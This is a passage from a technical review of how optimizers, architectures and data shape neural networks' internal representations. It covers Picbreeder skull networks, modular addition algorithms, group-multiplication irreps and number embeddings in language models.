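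They say that the trained networks have a "fractured entangled representation". Fractured means that the network handles a single regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, with several separate mechanisms. Entangled means that features which should be independent affect one another, so that changing the size of the apple also changes its stem. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and independent features can vary separately. These terms describe how the network computes its output as well as its activations.

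Two networks that compute |x| give a simple example of fracture. The first has a single hidden neuron that computes |x|, and the second adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). If one outgoing weight in each network rises from 1 to 1.5, the first network's output becomes 1.5|x|, which is still symmetric, but only one side of the second network's output gets steeper. Their similarity matrices also differ, because the inputs 1 and −1 have identical representations in the first network and perpendicular ones in the second.

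The skull networks therefore add a nonlinear example to Braun and colleagues' evidence that networks with very different internals can produce the same outputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem that ReLU networks computing the same function usually have matching hidden layers. That theorem assumes generic weights and exactly equal functions, while the converted skull network has many zero weights, uses other activation functions, and matches the trained network very closely but not exactly.

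### Could a tidy representation be hidden?

Looking at neurons one at a time can make a layer seem more disordered than it is. In the two-neuron network for |x|, neither neuron is symmetric, but their sum is |x| and their difference is x. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees would therefore give one symmetric neuron, proportional to |x|, and another proportional to x. The trained skull network might likewise have a unified representation that only a rotation would reveal.

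Kumar and colleagues first tested this by rotating each layer's activations to line up with their principal components. For |x| with inputs spread evenly around zero, the rotation would recover the symmetric neuron. For the trained skull network, the rotated images looked slightly more organised but nothing like those of the evolved network.

Next, they changed a whole column of a weight matrix in a random direction, instead of a single weight. Rotating a layer doesn't make any random direction more or less likely, so if two layers differed only by a rotation, random changes would have the same range of effects on both. But the evolved network's picture usually changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained network's picture became distorted. A rotation alone can't explain that, but a difference in scale might contribute, because random changes matter most along directions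 in which the activations are large.

The mixture of activation functions wasn't the cause either. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks made only of ReLU neurons, and some of the hidden images in the skull version contained skull shapes, but with irregular fine patterns on top that cancelled out by the last layer.

Kumar and colleagues judged all these comparisons by eye, without a numerical score for fracture. The contrast is also less absolute than the skull example suggests. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues repeated the butterfly experiment in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) and found that some neurons in the ordinary trained network captured the butterfly's symmetry.

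### What differed besides the optimizer?

The two skull networks have the same layered architecture in the final comparison, but they came from very different searches.

| | Evolved skull | Trained skull |
|---|---|---|
| What guided the changes | People's choices | The gradient of the loss |
| Target | None fixed in advance | The finished skull |
| Architecture during the search | Grew from a tiny network | Full size throughout |
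| Early stages | Simple patterns, then symmetry, then a face | Increasingly accurate skulls |

The most important factor may be that Picbreeder was not given this skull as a target. Kumar and colleagues chose it after people had found it. Earle and colleagues report that evolution fails when its only objective is to reproduce a known Picbreeder image, whereas gradient descent on a fixed network works well.

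Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), who used NEAT to evolve networks to reproduce fixed target images from Picbreeder. These networks had many more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, although size is only an indirect sign of fracture. NEAT produced both sets of networks, but only the originals came from open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues therefore infer that the open-ended search may matter more than NEAT itself, and they write that the problem is "almost certainly not exclusive to SGD".

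The order of discovery is one possible reason. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of its lineage, well before any of them looked like a skull. Later networks inherited that symmetry and built on it. People tend to like symmetric pictures, so their choices probably helped preserve the symmetry.

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures instead of human visitors, and kept everything else the same as far as they could. The resulting pictures were clearly different from the human ones. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the models reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues compared the pictures and their ancestry but not the networks' internals, so it's unknown whether the models' choices also led to less unified networks.

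A network's wiring also affects its internals. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised the weights of its connections, and trained it with Adam. Many of the hidden images became roughly symmetric, but the trained network was less well organised than the evolved one.

They also got more regular internals without using evolved wiring. They trained a dense network, removed one of each pair of neurons with nearly the same activation image, retrained, and repeated. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its activation images clearer and more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods didn't have this effect when they cut networks to the same size, so having few weights wasn't enough. Depth also mattered, and the best number of layers varied from picture to picture.

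Do and colleagues accept much of Kumar and colleagues' account, but they call the evidence for unified factored representations limited because people curated the process that produced the pictures. The sample also contains only three pictures, each drawn by a small network with a two-dimensional input.

These networks are very different from language models, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. They point out that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got 10 when it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, and wrong answers are only indirect evidence about a model's internals. Sheppard and colleagues note that researchers have also found regular structures in language models, including for counting, colours and days of the week.

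Kumar and colleagues didn't measure whether separate SGD runs produce similar networks. Fractured networks could still match across runs. For example, if every seed produced the same two ReLU neurons for |x|, all the runs would be fractured but identical. Testing this for the skull would mean training the skull network from several seeds and comparing the layers.

### Gradient descent with a different loss

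Sheppard and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could produce more regular internals if the loss asked for them. They added a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO). It is an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress its input. In one version, it compresses each neuron's entire activation image, 65,536 numbers, into just two. The main network minimises

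task loss + λ · (the autoencoder's reconstruction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular images are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. Two details keep it from becoming too easy to satisfy. The researchers rescale each neuron's activations to a standard size, so the main network can't reduce the error by shrinking them. They also train the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best, so it doesn't learn to accommodate the irregular ones.

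With this penalty, networks trained on the butterfly had more symmetric hidden images, although they drew its small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the seed, and some runs failed to draw the butterfly well. As in the original study, the researchers judged regularity by eye.

For a numerical test, they trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. On tasks like this, a network often memorises the training problems long before it can solve the others, a delay known as grokking. The penalty worked best on attention weights, which control how much each position in the input draws on the others. The table shows the median number of training steps, over eight seeds, before the network solved at least 99% of the unseen problems. All runs also used weight decay.

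| Added penalty | Compressing one attention weight across problems | Compressing a layer's attention weights for one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Autoencoder trained selectively | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Autoencoder trained on everything | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Random autoencoder, never trained | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |

The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. In the right-hand column, even an untrained autoencoder gave a threefold speedup, so any pressure toward simpler activations may provide some of the benefit. The penalty also adds computation to each step. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the penalty by trial and error, but they chose a weight decay that reliably worked in about 100,000 steps rather than the fastest one, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

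All these networks still learned by gradient descent, using Adam or a close variant, so gradient descent doesn't make fractured internals inevitable. Sheppard and colleagues blame ordinary losses, which they call "underspecified" because they measure only whether the outputs are correct. But when a loss is underspecified, the rest of the training setup, including the optimizer, determines which solution the network learns. In the butterfly experiments, that setup didn't favour the unified solution without help. The new penalty, like weight decay, adds to the inductive bias but not to the implicit bias.

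### Teaching evolved activations to a network

Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, also combined evolution and gradient descent, but they evolved activations instead of weights. For each training image, they started with many noisy activation patterns in an early layer of an untrained network. They kept the patterns that led the rest of the network closest to the correct label, averaged pairs of them, added noise, and repeated. They then fixed the best pattern and moved on to a later layer.

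Gradient descent then trained a deeper network to reproduce these patterns. Only its final classification layer learned directly from the output targets. Without data augmentation, the deeper network was nearly as accurate as one trained with ordinary SGD: 88.3% against 89.1% on CIFAR-10, and 61.6% against 62.3% on CIFAR-100.

The activations of ordinary SGD networks were far from the evolved patterns, with a cosine distance close to 1, where 0 means identical and 2 means opposite. But this measure compares neurons by position, so reordering the same neurons can produce a large distance. Vegesna and Dahal also didn't report the distance between two SGD networks trained from different seeds, which might be just as large.

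A second comparison uses similarities between images, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect it. Networks trained on the evolved patterns tended to separate the classes more clearly in their first block of layers than SGD networks did. This is better evidence that the internals differ, but the separation probably came from the targets, because the search had used the correct labels to choose the patterns for that block. Gradient descent could learn these internals when the loss specified them, but ordinary training on the labels produced different ones.

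## Do networks trained on the same small task find the same algorithm?

The skull and butterfly networks are hard to compare because nobody knows in advance what a good mechanism for drawing a skull looks like. Modular addition is easier to study because the complete task fits in a small table, mathematicians understand it fully, and researchers can often read a trained network's method from its weights.

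The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 2. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. It trains on some of the p² possible pairs and has to predict the answers for the rest.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers learn to turn addition into rotation. Here is the method for 5 + 4 with p = 7:

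1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart. The 5 is at 257.1 degrees and the 4 at 205.7. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9. The network never handles the angles themselves, but it can combine the stored values using cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching formula for the sine. Here the first formula gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees.
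3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between its position and 102.9 degrees. The 2 is exactly there, so it scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62.

The numbers can also go around the circle in larger steps. At frequency k, each step is k times as long, so frequency 2 puts the 1 at 102.9 degrees and the 2 at 205.7. The method still works, but different wrong answers now come close to the right one. Averaging the scores from several frequencies therefore increases the right answer's lead:

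| Frequencies used (p = 7) | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

Combining frequencies matters more for larger moduli. With p = 113, frequency 14 alone gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, but frequency 35 gives the same answer a score of −0.990.

### The same method with different frequencies

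Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the sums with p = 113, using AdamW. In their main network, five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing every other frequency from the logits lowered the loss by 70%. They then examined four more seeds and found the same method each time, but not the same frequencies:

| Run | Main frequencies, out of 56 |
|---|---|
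| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Across all ten pairs of runs, there are three matching frequencies (31, 42 and 52). If each run's frequencies were random, the expected number of matches would be 2.8.

No frequency is special, because the task is symmetric. If we rename every number a as 8a, modulo 113, sums still come out right, because 8a + 8b = 8(a + b), but a wave of frequency 14 in the new names is a wave of frequency 1 in the old ones. When the modulus is prime, some renaming turns any frequency into any other. The starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every number, so only chance differences in those weights, or in which sums are in the training set, can favour one frequency.

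These networks share a family of solutions without sharing the member. The difference matters for similarity scores. If an embedding contained only a run's main frequencies, all equally strong, the CKA between two runs would be the number of frequencies they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use. For the main network and seed 4 it would be 1/√20, or 0.22. For the main network and seed 1 it would be 0, even though both add by rotation. (Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, since networks with different frequencies give different scores to the wrong answers.)

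### The Clock and the Pizza

Step 2 requires the network to multiply values that come from different inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies one signal by a weight that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the Clock. They found a second method, the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention weights were constant and so couldn't do this multiplication.

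The Pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 5 and 4, the midpoint is 0.90 from the centre, at 231.4 degrees. For 0 and 2, which have the same answer, it is 0.62 from the centre, at 51.4 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

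The network then has to give the same answer for opposite ends of a line. Doubling the angle does this, and the network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since cos 2t is close to |cos t| − |sin t|. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so the network doesn't need to multiply.

The method is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For 6 and 3, the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. Combining several frequencies reduced this weakness in the Pizza network, which got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

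Which method a network learned depended largely on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant attention with ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock.

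Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' test, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones did. The test is strict because it requires the leading principal components to be almost pure waves, and principal components can mix two equally strong frequencies. Some embeddings that failed may therefore still have been built from waves, although others formed something closer to a line.

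### Are these really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they are not. They looked at what each first-layer neuron receives before its nonlinearity. For a frequency that puts the two numbers at angles α and β, this is approximately

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron has learned. They proved that if each neuron's two shifts are equal, the whole group of neurons depends only on the sum of the two points, which is the Pizza's disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps both positions separately, and the data form a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

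In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were usually nearly equal, whether attention was constant or ordinary. Even the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published had the disc, with two directions explaining over 99% of the variation for the frequency examined. The torus appeared in networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

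That conclusion may go too far. The shared disc shows that the two kinds of network feed their neurons similar information. But in Zhong and colleagues' examples, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. So attention does change the computation, though the change may not be large enough to count as a new algorithm.

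*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods more abstractly, by analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, but only one of them, 10, also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows the possibilities to answers close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer.

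They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for p = 113, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score. This agrees well with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

The waves themselves appear in several architectures. McCracken and colleagues found them in transformers and ordinary feedforward networks with one to four layers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports them in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time.

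### Combining permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the question to other groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network is given two reorderings and has to name the single reordering with the same effect as doing one after the other.

Every finite group has a short list of basic ways to write its elements as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Mathematicians call these irreducible representations, or irreps ("representation" here doesn't mean a layer's activations). For modular addition, the irreps are a trivial one, which represents every number by 1, and rotations, one for each frequency. The group of reorderings of five objects has six nontrivial irreps. The simplest, "sign", records only whether a reordering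 takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another, "standard", uses 4-by-4 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network looks up matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. They found evidence of this method across seven groups and two architectures. But networks differed in which irreducible representations (irreps) they used for the matrices, and in how many. Across 50 random seeds on permutations of five objects, networks most often learned the sign and standard irreps, less often three of the others, and never the largest one. The paper calls this weak universality, in which all networks follow a common principle, as opposed to strong universality, in which they would all have the same features.

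*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputed this reading. It describes the same kind of network in terms of cosets, which are blocks of related group elements. For example, the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place form one coset. A network can work out where the combined reordering sends an object by tracking which cosets the inputs belong to, without multiplying any matrices.

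The two descriptions overlap more than they seem to. The entries of the standard matrices combine facts such as "this reordering moves the first object to third place", so weights that encode cosets also look like weights that encode the standard irrep. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, credit later work by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues with reconciling the two descriptions.

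Jeong and colleagues also tested how far the answer can be predicted before training. They proved that any subspace of the inputs that respects the task's symmetry must consist of complete irreps. For five objects, two irreps tie as the smallest that can distinguish all 120 reorderings. Networks trained from 20 seeds on the same training set all learned the same one, which is the one the coset account describes. In all five runs where the embeddings started slightly closer to the other irrep, the network learned that one instead.

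So here, networks trained from different seeds learned the same member of the family. Unlike the frequencies, these two irreps can't be interchanged by renaming, so training could really favor one over the other. Jeong and colleagues don't know why one is favored. Small weights don't seem to explain it, because Chughtai and colleagues report that the irrep learned less often performs better for the same weight norm.

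### Why a large margin favours waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that waves give the largest possible margin in a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLUs. Given a and b, each neuron adds (u_a + v_b)²·w_c to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights.

The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, for whichever sum has the smallest lead, with the weights limited to a fixed norm. Morwani and colleagues used the L₂,₃ norm, which takes the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. For a prime p > 2, at least 4(p − 1) neurons and all p² sums as data, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

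- Each active neuron's u, v and w are waves of a single frequency, and the shifts of u and v add up to the shift of w.
- Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The task's symmetry makes all sums equivalent, so start with the average lead over all sums and all wrong answers. Expanding the square gives u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b. The first two terms contribute nothing on average, since neither depends on both inputs.
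2. Write u, v and w as sums of waves. The remaining term becomes a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in u, v and w. Different frequencies don't interact.
3. Because each contribution is a product of three strengths, it pays to concentrate. Splitting a neuron's squared length equally between two frequencies gives 2·(1/√2)³, only 71% of what one frequency gives.
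4. The average lead doesn't depend on which frequencies the neurons use, but the smallest lead does. It is largest when all the wrong answers are tied, as in the last row of the table for p = 7, and this requires every frequency.

They also constructed a network that gives every answer correctly without single-frequency neurons, so low loss alone doesn't require such neurons. This network has a smaller margin, however.

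### How much of this comes from the optimizer?

The theorem is weaker evidence for implicit bias than it first appears, because without an explicit penalty, gradient descent on this network tends toward a KKT point for the Euclidean norm, not the L₂,₃ norm. Dividing one neuron's squared length equally among four copies leaves the Euclidean norm unchanged but halves the output, so minimizing the Euclidean norm favours fewer neurons. Minimizing the L₂,₃ norm does not. Morwani and colleagues added an L₂,₃ penalty to the loss in their experiments with squaring networks, so those networks reflect a preference that the researchers put into the training objective.

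Explicit penalties matter in the other experiments too. Without weight decay or another regulariser, Nanda and colleagues' transformers memorised the training sums but never learned the rest. Jeong and colleagues' networks failed to generalise within 100,000 steps without weight decay.

The symmetry of the task explains much of what remains, because it makes waves the natural building blocks. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses this symmetry to predict the embeddings for other operations. For instance, the powers of 3 modulo 7 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents, so the predicted circle for multiplication has the numbers in that order. Jeong and colleagues also cite work by Mallinar and colleagues in which a model that isn't a neural network learned features for the same wave-based method,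 so the waves aren't peculiar to neural networks trained by gradient descent.

Gradient descent probably helps decide which frequency each neuron gets. When the starting weights are tiny and the data include every sum, gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss begins by increasing the same sum of products as in step 2. If a frequency has strength x in all three lists and its shifts line up, x grows at a rate proportional to x². If one frequency starts 10% stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only 11-fold by the time the stronger one would become infinite in this approximation. One frequency therefore comes to dominate each neuron, even without a penalty on the weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the frequencies emerge from random starting weights through a "lottery ticket mechanism".

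The theorem's prediction that every frequency appears holds for some trained networks and fails for others:

| Network | Penalty | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring network, modular addition | L₂,₃ | Every frequency |
| One-layer ReLU network, no trainable embedding | Weight decay | About every frequency |
| ReLU network with a trainable embedding or more layers | Weight decay | A handful |
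| Nanda and colleagues' transformers | Weight decay | 3 to 5 of 56 |
| Squaring network, five objects | L₂,₃ | Every nontrivial irrep |
| Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks, five objects | Weight decay | Usually 2 of 6 irreps |

McCracken and colleagues, who compared the ReLU networks in the second and third rows, don't know why a trainable embedding or an extra layer reduces the number of frequencies so sharply. Using fewer frequencies lets separate runs differ more. If a network uses every frequency, the seed can't change which ones it uses, and if the frequencies are about equally strong, any two runs will have nearly the same similarity matrix. When a network uses only four of 56, there are 367,290 possible sets, so two runs with different seeds can look unrelated.

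## What happens when data, architecture and optimizer are changed one at a time?

In modular addition, no frequency was special, so which ones a network learned could depend on chance. In ordinary text, periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out because people write numbers in base 10 and use round ones more often. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models represent numbers, varying the data, the architecture and the optimizer separately.

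### Spikes and remainders

Fu and colleagues used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly language models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 repeat at each period as the numbers increase. Every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings, had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

They also tested whether a single embedding reveals its number's remainder after division by T. For T = 10, the remainder is just the last digit. They trained a linear classifier to predict the remainder and corrected its accuracy for guessing:

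score = 100 · (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Naming the last digit correctly 55% of the time gives a score of 50.

A spike in the Fourier spectrum doesn't guarantee a good classifier score. Suppose each embedding is a single number, +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The Fourier transform pools all 1,000 embeddings, so the noise largely averages out, and the power at period 2 is about 41 times the power at neighbouring periods. The classifier uses only one embedding at a time, so it would get the parity right about 58% of the time, for a score of 16. Real embeddings have many entries, which the classifier can combine to reduce the noise, but only if the periodic signal extends into directions where the noise is small.

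Fu and colleagues proved the point with a different construction. Place each number on a line at A · (last digit) + B · (the remaining digits), so that 347 goes to 7A + 34B. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on A. If B is more than 9A, the numbers lie in their usual order. A ten-class linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, and every ten consecutive numbers include each last digit once, so it gets at most 109 of the 1,000 right. (Such a large B also strengthens the neighbouring periods, so the spike would barely show on a plot. The noisy example doesn't have this problem.)

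### Changing the text

For the controlled comparisons, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They began with a transformer trained with Muon and changed only the data or how much of it the model could see at once.

| Change | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
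| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | About 0 |

Swapping replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other documents, so "365" would no longer tend to appear near "days". Random replacement drew each number separately, according to how often it occurs in the whole collection.

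The spikes remained after every one of these changes. The same periods stand out when each number is represented only by its frequency in the training text. None of the edits changed those overall frequencies much, so the experiment shows that the spikes don't need context, but not that they would appear whatever the data.

Models need context to learn readable remainders, and more than one kind of context contributes. A model that never saw two numbers together still scored 45.0, so the surrounding words carry a good deal of information about the last digit. Most of the rest came from seeing other numbers nearby.

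### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and compared the transformer with two recent recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and with an older recurrent network, the LSTM.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not tested | About 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | Not tested | 39 |

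All of the models had the spikes, and the LSTM's were even more prominent than the transformer's. But the plain LSTM's embeddings varied so unevenly among numbers with the same remainder that the variation hid the periodic signal. Using 4 layers instead of 12 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the last-digit score to 39 and the parity score to 85. This test is more informative than comparing two whole architectures because it traces much of the failure to the lack of residual connections.

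Simon and colleagues list it as an open problem in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations. The answer can depend heavily on the measure, as it does for number embeddings. The plain LSTM has learned what the transformer learned if we compare their spikes, but almost none of it if we compare their remainders.

Changing the optimizer had a smaller effect than the largest changes to the data or architecture, and which optimizer led depended on the architecture. Muon led by 13.3 points for the transformer, while AdamW led by 3.4 points for Mamba-2, a gap small enough that a different seed might erase it. The Muon runs used AdamW to update the embeddings, so Muon could affect them only through the rest of the network.

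Some of the difference may come from how fast the models learn. The transformer's scores rose smoothly throughout training, and eight published models, ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, all scored above 99 on the last digit. An optimizer that is ahead after 10 billion tokens therefore might not lead to a different final representation.

### Learning to add from scratch

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition problems, using two seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. To add 257,804 and 125,609, the model has to compute 804 + 609 = 1,413, write 413 and carry 1. Every output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Because 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, the remainders after division by those numbers are useful. Muon and AdamW both produced the same spikes and nearly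 perfect scores for all three.

In the other version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. The remainders could not be read out with either optimizer, and the spectra varied with both the optimizer and the seed. With Muon, the spectral peaks fell at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a model that eventually solved unseen problems.

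A further comparison changed only the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, splitting numbers into groups of three digits produced the usual spikes and remainders, while giving most numbers their own token produced neither. Changing the number base also changed which remainders the models learned. Models trained in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, and models trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, can't be split into coprime factors, so the problem doesn't divide into smaller independent ones. That may be right, but sums also wrap around in base 16, and parity would still be useful there, so wrapping around can't be the whole explanation for why models learn remainders.

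These results suggest that the optimizer matters most when the task puts few constraints on the representation. The shared-code experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues fits this pattern, since networks trained with SGD and with simplified Muon gave different answers only for combinations missing from the training set.

The addition runs are weak evidence for it, though. Each optimizer was run with only two seeds, and the two AdamW runs differed from each other, so we can't tell how much of the contrast with Muon is due to the optimizer. The unsuccessful AdamW run also didn't fit all its training problems, so it isn't an example of the optimizer determining which of several equally well-fitting solutions is found.

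### Which text is hard to predict?

A larger comparison used the models' predictions instead of their embeddings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained GPT-style models with six optimizers, including Adam and Muon, and measured each model's loss on thousands of batches of unseen text. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by a nearly constant 0.07 across these batches, so Muon's performance relative to Adam's depended little on the text.

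Zhang and colleagues compared models by subtracting each one's average loss and calculating how closely the remaining values agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. After about 2,000 steps, models trained with each of the five other optimizers scored above 0.95 against a model trained with Adam. The same was true for models with different starting weights, several kinds of attention, or half the width, but not for one a twelfth as wide. Changing the data had a much larger effect. When one model was trained on general web pages and the other on scientific papers or computer code, agreement never reached 0.95, even if both used Adam.

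This is good evidence that the data matter more than the optimizer in determining which text a language model predicts poorly. It is weaker evidence that the models compute the same function, because some passages are harder to predict for any competent model, and averaging over a batch hides differences on individual words. The loss also depends only on the probability of the actual next word, so two models with the same loss could spread the remaining probability over quite different words.

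When Zhang and colleagues trained models from identical weights with different optimizers, the models' hidden activations became less similar as training continued. However, the researchers used cosine similarity, which depends on the order of the neurons, so a measure that doesn't, such as CKA, might have stayed high.

They also proved that networks trained with gradient descent, simplified Adam and simplified Muon can have different weights but the same pattern of losses. The proof covers a two-layer linear network in which every direction of the target is equally strong, so the optimizers can't diverge as they normally would, by learning strong and weak directions in different orders.

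### Does Muon learn different features?

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers using the same architecture, data and training budget, and tuned the learning rate and its schedule separately for each optimizer. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and two sizes of GPT-2 on web text.

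The networks trained with Muon had the best average performance on corrupted images and misspelled text. The researchers also froze the vision networks and trained new linear classifiers on top of them to classify satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon matched or beat the other optimizers in all eight combinations of network and task. SGD's features transferred better than Adam's in the convolutional network, but Adam's transferred better in the transformer, so the effect of the optimizer again depends on the architecture.

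Two measurements of the hidden layers accompanied these results. The first was the margin by which a linear classifier attached to each layer scored the correct answer above the highest-scoring wrong answer. The second was effective rank, which measures how many directions a representation uses, weighted by their strength. It is 2 for two equally strong directions and about 1.4 when their squared strength is split 90–10.

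| Optimizer | ViT-S margin, last layer | ViT-S effective rank | GPT-2 effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.74 | 3.39 | Not tested |
| Adam | 3.13 | 1.86 | 11.12 |
| Muon | 3.29 | 6.88 | 16.00 |

The effective ranks are averages over 12 layers, and SGD had a higher one than Muon in a few middle layers of ViT-S. The margins are harder to interpret because Ruan and colleagues didn't divide them by the size of the weights or activations, so a network can have a larger margin just because all its scores are larger.

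Their theorem explains how such differences could arise in a one-layer linear classifier. The classes form equal groups, as breeds of dog do within the larger class of dogs. Each input has a part of strength a that it shares with its group and a part of strength b, at least as large, that belongs to its class alone. Training from zero builds up one component of the output that separates groups and another that separates classes within a group. With n classes per group, the ratio of the group component to the class component is

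- √(a²n + b²)/b for simplified Muon
- 1 + an/b for sign descent, the simplified Adam

If a = b = 1 and n = 100, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for sign descent, so sign descent relies much more on telling groups apart. Ruan and colleagues proved that, at any given loss, Muon's smaller ratio gives it a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than sign descent. Muon is also higher than gradient descent on both measures, except at extremely low losses. The proof assumes that the number of groups and the number of classes per group both grow without limit, and "representation" in it means the classifier's output, not a hidden layer.

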